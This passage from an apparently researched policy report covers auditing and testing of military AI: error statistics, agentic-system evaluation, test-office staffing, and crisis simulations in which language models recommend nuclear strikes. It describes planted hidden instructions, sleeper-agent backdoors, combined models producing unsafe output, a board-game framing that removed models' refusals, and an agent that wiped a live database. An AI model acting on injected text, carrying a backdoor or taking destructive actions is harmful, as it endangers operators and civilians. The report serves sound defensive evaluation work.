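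The inspector general also depends on specialists in the commands to collect evidence while it is fresh, and few of them remain. About 200 people once worked on preventing and assessing civilian harm, and the department has cut roughly 90 percent of those posts, according to Straight Arrow News. Central Command later refilled a few of its posts. At an hour per strike, one person would need more than six working years to check the records of the roughly 13,000 AI-assisted strikes in Iran.

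Sampling makes the task manageable, since one person could review 400 randomly chosen strikes in about ten weeks and estimate, to within about five percentage points, what share relied on an outdated source. Every strike with a credible report of civilian deaths would still need its own investigation. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues for going further, with a rule the Pentagon lacks: grave civilian harm would trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account.

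Legislatures can make findings public and withhold money, but individual members have little power to force the release of records. In March more than 120 House Democrats and 46 Senate Democrats asked about the strike on a school in Iran. In their letter, the House members asked whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target. Democrats were the minority in both chambers and could not issue subpoenas on their own. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that lawmakers were still asking for the findings in July.

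Outside bodies can establish a good deal without anyone's permission. Amnesty dated the wall from satellite images, and a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. However, outsiders cannot see what was on a targeting officer's screen and have to rely on the military's account. Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, asked whether AI had contributed to an American strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi on 2 February 2024. A military spokesperson replied that there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting. That answer would be reassuring if the command logged every use of AI, but without complete logs, investigators might have found no indication even if AI had been used.

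### Secrecy, suppliers and retention

Much of an audit trail will be more secret than the report it supports, because it names sources and shows how the military collects information. A reader without the right clearance may be unable to see the source behind a citation, but the system can still show its date, its general type and the number of independent origins. The full log needs strong protection, since an adversary who stole it would learn what the military looks for and what fools it.

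Wei and Shu use the term "audit asymmetry" for cases in which only the provider can see why a model refused a request or altered an answer. A contract should therefore give the military the hidden instructions, the filter records and notice of every version change. Suppliers also have good reason to want access to the logs, because they cannot fix errors they never see. They can receive selected cases with the operational details removed, but should not be able to edit or delete the originals. This precaution matters more where supplier and customer work closely together, as at Central Command's headquarters, where Palantir staff with high-level clearances keep the software running.

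Text records take little storage. If each of the 100,000 users reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) generated 20 records a day of 50 kilobytes each, a day's records would total 100 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Images and video take far more space, but records that refer to the same file can share one fixed copy.

Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. The analyst's note about the Minab site was almost seven years old when the missiles struck, so a five-year limit would have erased the best evidence that someone had noticed the school. Source records should last at least as long as any target entry that depends on them, and an incident should suspend all deletion. Old logs also hold personal information about people who turned out to be civilians, which is a good reason to restrict who may search them. It is easy to forget to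 keep the model itself. Suppliers retire versions within a year or two, and unless the contract requires a working copy to be kept, investigators will have the prompt and the documents but will be unable to rerun them on the same model.

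## Testing before fielding and keeping the results valid

Testing gives an armed force a chance to find an error before anyone acts on it, whereas audit records help investigators explain the error afterwards. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* describes test and evaluation as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave and perform. That evidence covers one version of a system doing one kind of work under particular conditions, so a force has to keep checking that the evidence still applies to the system in use.

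### The procedure in order

The table applies the eight testing steps to a hypothetical tool that reads cargo manifests for a navy and flags those that may list parts for a nuclear programme.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the permitted use | The tool may flag manifests for an analyst to check. It may not state what a ship is carrying or draft intelligence reports. |
| 2. Set the acceptable error | It may miss at most 1 in 100 manifests that list such parts and wrongly flag at most 1 in 50 of the others. |
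| 3. Build the cases | Customs experts collect manifests for cargoes that inspectors have opened. A separate team writes deceptive ones. |
| 4. Test the component | Testers run the tool alone on manifests its developer has never seen. |
| 5. Test it with operators | Analysts use the tool at working speed, with some wrong flags and some missed cargoes. |
| 6. Decide on fielding | A named official accepts, restricts or rejects the tool. |
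| 7. Monitor | Staff check a random sample of manifests every day, including some that the tool did not flag. |
| 8. Retest or withdraw | A new model version, a new region or a rise in errors triggers new tests. If the tool fails them, staff go back to the old version or to manual checks. |

Officials should settle the first two steps before anyone runs a test, or they may choose limits that the tool has already met. They need separate limits for missed parts and false alarms, because a tool could miss nothing by flagging every manifest. If nuclear parts are rare, most of the tool's alarms will be false even if it meets both limits.

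The permitted use has to be narrow enough to test, because a chatbot that scores well on summarising shipping news may still be poor at judging whether a valve is meant for a reactor.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational testing, or testing under realistic conditions. It separates the data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth private, and none of its cases may appear in the other three. A model whose developer has seen the test cases can score well on them even if it performs badly on other cases. This separation is hard to guarantee for a commercial language model, because the supplier may have trained it on much of the public internet. Testers can avoid this problem by using manifests that have never been online or by writing new ones.

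### Putting faults into the test

Most test cases should resemble ordinary work, but some should contain the faults that careless staff, broken equipment and adversaries produce. The manual requires the testers' private data to allow for erroneous inputs, and requires tests against data poisoning and attempts to deceive the system.

| Fault | How testers can create it | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
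| Stale data | Supply a site record that nobody has verified for seven years | The system shows the record's age and does not present it as current |
| Spoofed sensor data | Make a ship's broadcast position disagree with its radar track | It reports the conflict |
| Missing input | Disconnect a feed or remove a page from a manifest | It reports the gap and does not guess what was there |
| Poisoned training data | Train a test copy on data that includes known corrupted examples | Data checks find the examples, or tests reveal their effect |
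| Hidden instructions | Place a sentence in a web page telling the system to ignore a certain ship | It treats the sentence as text to analyse and does not obey it |

Faults can also occur together, as a stale record and a disconnected system did at Minab. A tester who tried each fault separately might have passed software that failed when both were present. Five faults, each present or absent, give only 32 combinations, so testers can try them all. Twenty faults give more than a million, so testers usually make sure only that every pair is covered.

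Poisoned training data is the hardest of these faults to find in a finished product. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models that someone has altered to behave normally until they meet a particular trigger. They cite research suggesting that this hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including attempts by testers to provoke it. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one document in a million, testers who choose documents at random will almost never include it. Because test scores cannot rule out such a trigger, buyers need evidence about where the training data came from and who could alter the model.

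### What 300 error-free trials show

A system that answers all 300 independent test questions correctly could still have an error rate of almost 1 percent. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^300, which is 5 percent when p is 0.99 percent. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate is therefore about 1 percent. At that rate, a system handling 10,000 queries a day would make about 100 errors daily.

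If a system makes no errors in testing, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on its error rate, at 95 percent confidence. For 300 error-free trials, that limit is about 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials cannot show that.

| Error-free trials | 95 percent upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day at that bound, with 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
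| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

If one error occurs, testers need more trials, about 473, to show that the error rate is below 1 percent. They should choose the number of trials in advance, because people who keep adding trials until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad system.

Expert time soon limits the size of a test. If an expert needs 20 minutes to establish the right answer to each question, 300 questions take 100 hours, but 30,000 take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. For difficult judgments, few armed forces will ever have enough test cases to demonstrate a very low error rate, so they will have to rely partly on reviewers and on limits to what the system may do.

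These figures are also too optimistic, because real cases are rarely independent. If 300 satellite images come from 30 passes over the same area, the ten images from each pass share light, weather and angle. In the worst case, the system gets all ten right or all ten wrong. The testers then have only 30 independent trials, with an upper bound of nearly 10 percent. Asking one question 300 times measures only how consistently the system answers that question.

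Test cases are also usually unrepresentative. Manifests known to conceal nuclear parts mostly come from shipments that inspectors caught, so the test cases probably leave out the smugglers who hide their cargo best. An adversary who learns what the tool looks for will also change the paperwork.

A random sample also contains few of the queries that matter most. If one query in 100 could lead to the use of force, a sample of 300 will include about three. Even if the system answers all three correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for such queries is 63 percent at 95 percent confidence. Testers should therefore sample the dangerous queries and report their error rate separately, even if the overall score looks excellent.

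### Operators, the assurance case and the decision to field

The number of errors that reach a commander depends on both the software's error rate and how many errors analysts catch. If a system makes 100 errors a day and analysts catch 80 percent of them, 20 get through. Testers can measure the share that analysts catch by planting errors, as in the unit exercises described earlier. Under the American manual, testers should also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it.

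*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. An official, not the testers, then decides whether to field the system, weighing the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. That official may reasonably accept a mediocre tool if troops would otherwise have something worse, but the record should include that reason and not list the tool as having passed.

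An assurance case gives the reasons for believing that a system is acceptable. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. For the manifest tool, the claim might be that trained analysts using it miss at most one in 100 manifests that list nuclear parts. The evidence might be a test in which the analysts missed none of 300 such manifests. To show why the result should hold at sea, the argument must establish that the test manifests resemble those the navy will meet, that the navy is using the same version of the tool, and that the analysts worked at a realistic pace.

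An official can easily overlook the argument, because the claim and the evidence look complete without it. A reviewer should ask for the argument in writing, then look for the assumption most likely to fail. In this case, that is probably the assumption that manifests from smugglers who were caught resemble those from smugglers who were not.

### Monitoring, retesting and withdrawal

A fielded system can get worse because its supplier changes it or its operating conditions change. The American manual tells testers to support monitoring, including automatic alerts and ways to return to an earlier version, and to enable timely detection of data drift (a change in the information the system receives).

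Random checks detect small changes slowly. If a system's error rate doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent and staff check 100 outputs a day, they should expect to find two errors a day instead of one, a difference they could not tell from chance on a single day. After a month they should have found about 60 errors instead of 30, which would make the change clear. A force needs both random checks and reruns of known cases. Rerunning several hundred every night would reveal a change in the software sooner, but it would not reveal that smugglers had adopted new paperwork.

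Withdrawing the tool also takes preparation. The supplier must keep the earlier version available, and the unit must keep enough people who can do the work by hand. A commander whose staff can no longer read manifests without the tool will be reluctant to switch it off, even if monitoring shows problems.

### Systems that choose their own steps

The procedure described so far suits a tool that receives an input and returns an answer, but an agentic system pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. Even if each step were right 99 percent of the time, a chain of 20 independent steps would be free of errors only about 82 percent of the time, unless the system corrected its own mistakes.

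Richard and colleagues, working in a research programme at Arcadia Impact, asked whether existing test methods work for such systems. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test and evaluation practices, counting a practice only if its description showed what testers examine, when, and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. The researchers then identified eight assumptions that the methods make about the system under test and sorted them into four groups: specifiability (whether testers can describe the system well enough in advance to design tests for it), stability (whether a result stays true), composability (whether tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves) and supervisability (whether a person can control the system).

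| Group | What established tests assume | How an agentic system weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | The system builds new actions from the tools it has |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and databases stay fixed | The list can grow after fielding |
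| Stability | Repeated trials are independent | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between trials |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored information changes behaviour without one |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The system may reorder its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents pass each other text that nobody specified in advance |
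| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | It acts quickly, changes over time and delegates work to other agents |

One of the study's scenarios shows why sampling classes of behaviour becomes difficult. An agentic system recommends how to assign units across a theatre of war. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attacking force, an hour before the attack, which would leave that force exposed when it is most vulnerable. A conventional method might class both as "unit reassignment" and test only one. If testers picked the maintenance unit, they would miss the dangerous proposal.

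A tester could make "moves that expose the main force" a separate class, but someone has to think of each such class beforehand. Twenty units with five possible tasks each can already be assigned in about 95 trillion ways. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers need to define the limits of the system's authority, since they cannot list everything it might propose.

In another scenario, a system maintains a map of ships for a naval task group. It combines radar, aircraft, submarine and allied reports, and chooses which sources to query when it finds a gap. When one officer relieves another, the system hands over its observations and inferences without distinguishing between them. If it tentatively infers during the night that a new radar contact is a warship that has stopped transmitting, the officer who arrives in the morning sees a warship on the map. The stored inference may also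 affect which sensors the system queries next.

Nobody has changed the software, so its version number is the same and the usual rules do not require a new test. But the system now behaves differently than it did in testing, because its memory has changed since then. Freezing the memory would keep the test result valid, but it would also stop the system from carrying the picture from one watch to the next, which is its purpose. Labelling inferences on the map would help the officer, but the test would still have been run on a system without those inferences in its memory.

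Tests of individual agents can also mislead. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two apparently safe models and obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 percent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination to cause harm, so the 43 percent figure does not estimate how often a military system would fail. But the experiment shows that two components that pass tests separately can still produce unsafe output when combined.

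### Narrower claims and evidence that expires

Richard and colleagues think that the public record cannot support broad claims that an agentic system is safe or reliable, but that testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature.

A bounded mission is the most practical starting point for testing. Makers of self-driving cars declare the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for, and test it within those limits. A navy could similarly approve a system to advise on merchant ships in one sea area, using nine named sources. The comparison is imperfect because a military system faces adversaries who may try to deceive it. They can create conditions outside the declared limits, perhaps without anyone noticing, so the system also needs a way to detect when it is operating outside them.

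Testers should judge the whole sequence of steps a system takes, as well as its final answer. A system might identify a ship correctly after opening another ship's record, but that method won't work reliably. Experts need a lot of time to read these sequences, so developers increasingly use other language models as judges. In the first expert-checked comparison of such judges, none did well on every type of task. Their verdicts can change when somebody rewords the grading instructions without changing the meaning. In another study, altering a system's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend these judges for exploring results and sorting cases, not for certifying a system.

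Enforced limits rely less on predicting what the system will do. A separate program checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks any that breaks a rule. For example, it could block an order to move a screening unit unless a commander had approved it. This works only for rules that a program can check, and "Do not weaken the main attack" is too vague for that. A commander can also still make a mistake by following a recommendation that breaks no rule.

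To measure variation, testers run the same task many times with the same version, settings, tools and starting memory. If 41 of 50 runs produce essentially the same plan, that result becomes the baseline for judging later behaviour. An average can hide consistent failure, because a system that succeeds in 90 percent of runs might fail every time on one task in ten. For a system with memory, Richard and colleagues also describe keeping a frozen copy in its certified state and giving it a sample of the live inputs the fielded system receives. If the two increasingly disagree, the memory has probably changed how the fielded system behaves.

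Finally, evidence should have an expiry date and a named owner. A result might lapse after three months, when behaviour moves outside the baseline, or when someone adds an agent or a data source. Regulators of medical devices can approve a limited range of changes in advance to avoid a full retest after every update, and a military could do the same. But nobody yet knows how much change should trigger a retest. Staff will spend their time retesting harmless changes if the threshold is too low, and the expiry rule will catch few outdated results if it is too high.

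Expiry dates and enforced limits seem the most practical options for an official who must act now, because neither requires a complete theory of how the system behaves. Judging whole sequences is equally important, but it currently depends on scarce experts or unreliable automated judges.

The study's largest omission is human supervision. Richard and colleagues identify it as one of the assumptions under strain but do not assess how to test it, because that would require experiments with people and a measured baseline of the system's behaviour. A force could therefore adopt all of these remedies and still not know whether the officer on watch can understand the system and stop it in time. The exercises with planted errors only partly address this, because they show whether people catch one wrong recommendation but not whether they can follow a system through dozens of steps.

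The study also did not test any agentic systems. Its conclusions rest on the systems' properties and on published methods, and many of its remedies come from early papers and have not been tried in military command. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. Even so, the companies that build the underlying models have similar difficulties. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes.

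### Testing Agent Network

The Pentagon is already introducing such a system, Agent Network, which it announced on 25 June 2026. Its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will not select or strike targets autonomously. Palantir and Lumbra are helping to build the network, and the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners.

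The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It does not specify who will do the testing, what error rate is acceptable or when the capability would be withdrawn. Press releases do not normally include test plans, so one may still exist, but the announcement gives a reviewer nothing to check. It also promises to deliver the capability on "aggressive timelines".

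Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, as saying that such agents have reduced weeks of analysts' work to an afternoon. He also mentions a company whose agent wiped a live database. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that some tasks will always be too complex for a language model because it performs a limited number of operations for each word it produces. That limit matters less for an agent that can run other programs, and testers can try a particular task to see whether it is too complex. A more immediate problem is that many Pentagon offices are building agents, and a defence intelligence official outside the programme said that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

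DoD Manual 5000.101, the Pentagon's main manual for operational testing of AI, concentrates on supervised learning, in which people train a model on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, which would rule out chatbots and probably most of the agents in Agent Network. Its instructions to testers still include planning for hallucinations, and its requirements for private test data, erroneous inputs and monitoring would suit a chatbot well, so a programme office could adopt them voluntarily. The exclusion appears in the December 2024 text, and anyone relying on that text would need to check whether a later version covers generative AI.

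The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, but its guidance is not mandatory. The assessment framework that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 defence act should eventually help. Before the framework is ready, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing of systems that contribute to decisions about using force.

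### Whether the test offices have enough people

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the armed services' testing and gives Congress and the defense secretary a second opinion. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its workforce from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), citing the GAO, reports that authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The starting figures probably differ because the second includes vacant posts.

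Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work. Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse, but that the cuts might not affect safety. The point about safety is plausible, because the services still run the tests themselves. But an independent office matters most when a service wants to field something that its own testers have doubts about.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had limited the depth and breadth of the office's oversight, and that a work stoppage on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also lost secure workspace, which made classified programmes harder to oversee. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that some of the remaining officers now have more programmes to cover,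 or programmes in areas of warfare they do not know well.

Staff also feared that the services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some operational tests. The GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring the office to oversee programmes on that route. The GAO's review covered weapon programmes, not the Pentagon's testing of decision-support software. But if the office struggles to cover weapons, it probably has few staff to spare for such software.

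Britain has a clearer plan for expanding its testing, though much of it has yet to be carried out. In a pilot called the AI Model Arena, the UK government is using an automated tool to compare suppliers' models against defence benchmarks. This could help buyers reject weak models cheaply. However, the tool tests the model only as a component, so a buyer would still need to test the chosen model with British data and operators.

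The Defence and Security Accelerator's *Delivering Future Advantage Through Testing and Evaluation* offered £1 million in total for new test methods and regulatory solutions. That is a small sum for so many unsolved problems, though this competition is only part of Britain's spending on testing. A written answer to Parliament, copied in Parallel Parliament's *Defence*, says the ministry's wider test programme should deliver its common tools and contracts by the early 2030s. The programme's future funding depended on an investment plan that was still to come. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) notes that recent reforms have made buying faster but have not necessarily dealt with what makes AI different. It recommends developing a market of trusted suppliers and assurance providers.

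The schedule is slow given how fast the government itself says AI is improving. The UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) says that AI capabilities are doubling every four months. If that pace continued, they would double more than a dozen times before 2031. British teams that want to field AI before then will probably have to design much of the testing themselves.

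## Testing language models for escalatory advice

A language model might describe a ship, its owner and its cargo correctly and still advise a commander to board it, risking a fight, when a radio call would have settled the matter.

Questions such as what to do about a ship have no established correct answer, so researchers test models in many invented crises and record how often, and how far, their choices escalate the conflict. They then compare a model's choices with those of other models, its own choices in repeated runs, or those of human experts.

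### How a crisis simulation works

The method comes largely from two studies published in early 2024. The first, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had a single model play eight invented countries at once. Each country had a short history and goals, some of which conflicted with other countries' goals. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. On each of 14 simulated days, the model wrote private reasoning for each country and picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. A second model summarised the consequences before the next day began.

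The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each of five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. They scored every action on an escalation scale.

| Kind of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
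| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

The points follow the formula 2^x − 4, with x running from 1 to 6. A country that takes one action from each of the first, third and fourth rows in a day scores 14. Thirty acts of de-escalation would offset the score of one nuclear strike. These weights are a judgment about how much worse each step is, so the researchers also tried two other scales.

None of the five models significantly reduced tensions over the two weeks in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and in some runs scores rose by more than half in a single day.

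A low average score can hide a model's worst actions. In the neutral scenario, Llama-2-Chat had the lowest average, 4.4, compared with 9.8 for GPT-4. But it took about six violent actions per simulation and launched four nuclear attacks in ten simulations, while GPT-4 did neither. Llama-2-Chat seems to have scored lower mainly because it took about a third as many actions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, March 2024) added a comparison with human experts. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, responded to a fictional confrontation between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams advised the president over two moves, with 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and, in a later version of the study, GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game.

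GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 roughly matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use an AI weapon for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis.

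The researchers also described every simulated player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath", and neither label significantly changed any model's choices. Staff who used these models to rehearse for a particular kind of leader would have learned very little about how that leader might react.

### Results from newer models

In Rivera and colleagues' game, a model ordering an attack could specify only the target country, so a strike on a barracks and a strike on a hospital would have scored the same. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes civilian from military targets. In 90 simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 17 to 67 percent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9. On a scale based on military doctrine, the civilian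 harm the models accepted rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. *WARBENCH* (2026) argues that tests of military models rely too heavily on tactical success and should examine legal and ethical limits.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set models against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, that were described in words, without numbers to show their severity.

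Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text makes clear that it did not.

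Deadlines appeared to change GPT-5.2's behavior a great deal. Against the other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak on Payne's scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 to 900. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who used only games without deadlines would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was very restrained.

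The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses single questions instead of playing out a crisis. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, which supplies AI to the Pentagon. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Eight models each answered 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

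In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 percent (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would have no sign that the next answer might be very different.

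### Why the results differ so much

Three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2 and got very different results. In one of them, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate.

| Study | GPT-5.2's role | Pressure in the set-up | Nuclear use |
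|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader over many turns | Escalation gains territory, and some games have deadlines | Tactical use or worse in 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Adviser in the final round | Launching guarantees victory | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser answering one question | Varied crises, some with an added threat to the state's survival | Under 2% of answers |

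The percentages measure different things, since a long game offers many more chances to use a nuclear weapon than one question does. The rules also reward different behaviour. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, so conceding usually means losing territory. This is a simpler explanation for why the models never conceded than the ones Payne suggests, which are their training or concern for their reputation.

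The list of permitted actions can also push a model towards an answer it would not otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers. In the arms-control questions, where the original options were to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions each time. The original escalation options did not include consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information, and asking for more information would have been the best advice about the Chinese ship.

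Small changes in wording can matter even more. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of runs when its side was winning comfortably and the prompt was in English. With the same prompt in Japanese, it never launched. Adding an instruction to reason in English, which the model was presumably doing already, raised the English rate to 93 percent. When the English prompt told the model to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so using Japanese is not a general remedy.

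Role-play affects the result as well. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. This made the models comparable but removed the refusals, a safeguard that might work in practice. Rivera and colleagues instead told the models that their actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation.

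Finally, the models in the studies by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues acted directly for their countries, while those in the other two 2026 tests recommended actions. No official received these recommendations, so even those two tests do not show how often a person would have followed them.

### Measures that reduce escalatory advice

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried two simple measures to reduce escalation in the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game. They lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and separately added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They ran ten simulations for each change on one small model, Mistral-7B.

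| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model to think about de-escalation worked much better than giving it facts about escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since officials will use them anyway and can control much of the risk with little effort.

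The experiment supports the second half of that argument better than the first. The researchers chose Mistral-7B as a hard case because they expected it to escalate more than the models in the original study. But its starting score of 6.37 was lower than those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in that study, so the case may have been easier than they thought. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation instruction, but with only ten simulations, the true rate could still be about one simulation in four. Tension still rose over the 14 days. The researchers did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so the calmer advice may have been worse in other ways.

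A de-escalation instruction also works only while it stays in place. Jensen and colleagues found that sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2. An officer under attack might easily type something similar. A force that relies on such an instruction should therefore prevent users from removing it and test it with the alarming language they are likely to add.

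### Objections to reading the games as forecasts

Critics can say that the models are imitating Cold War fiction and strategy books and that their choices reveal little about real advice. Payne's two states do resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and one leader's profile describes him as unpredictable and dramatic. Payne replies that a recognisable setting lets models draw on relevant knowledge, that each model played both sides, and that the three behaved very differently in the same setting. These differences show that the setting did not determine everything, but it could still have made all three more aggressive.

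Another objection is that escalation is sometimes the right choice. A threat can deter an attack, and GPT-5.2's restraint in the open-ended games encouraged opponents to push harder. A scale on which lower is always better would favour a model that gives in to every aggressor. Jensen and colleagues accept this point and do not call the differences between countries bias. Some states, such as Pakistan, do threaten early nuclear use, and a quarter of the reviewed answers with China as the acting state mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

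The tested models also lack the documents, tools and hidden instructions that a military system would have. Rivera and colleagues answer that military users would give a model goals and historical context, as the tests do, so the tests may still reveal something about the risks. But they call their study a proof of concept, and Jensen and colleagues say their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce real use.

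The 95 percent figure from Payne's games is therefore almost useless for estimating how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Comparisons within one test are much stronger evidence. If a model's recommendation changes when only the language, the country or the order of the options changes, the cause is the model, not how realistic the scenario is. A buyer can use this evidence without believing that any of the games resembles a war.

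### Using such tests before buying

A buyer should test the complete system, with its instructions, documents and tools, on scenarios close to its intended use. These should include cases where force is justified, such as an attack already under way, so that a system cannot pass by always recommending restraint. Experienced officers should respond to a sample of the same scenarios. Their answers will show where the system departs from professional judgment and how much the officers disagree, though they will not establish which answer is correct.

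The table gives five checks with invented limits. No study has established how much inconsistency is acceptable, so a named official has to choose the figures in advance, as with other error limits.

| Check | Method | Example of a result that bars use |
|---|---|---|
| Compare versions | Put the same 200 scenarios to the current and the proposed version | The new version recommends force in ten more scenarios, and expert reviewers find no good reason |
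| Vary the wording | Change the order of options, the language, the country and the deadline | A change that should not matter moves the advice from no force to force in more than 5% of scenarios |
| Measure consistency | Ask each question 20 times | Answers to the same question both recommend and reject force in more than 5% of scenarios |
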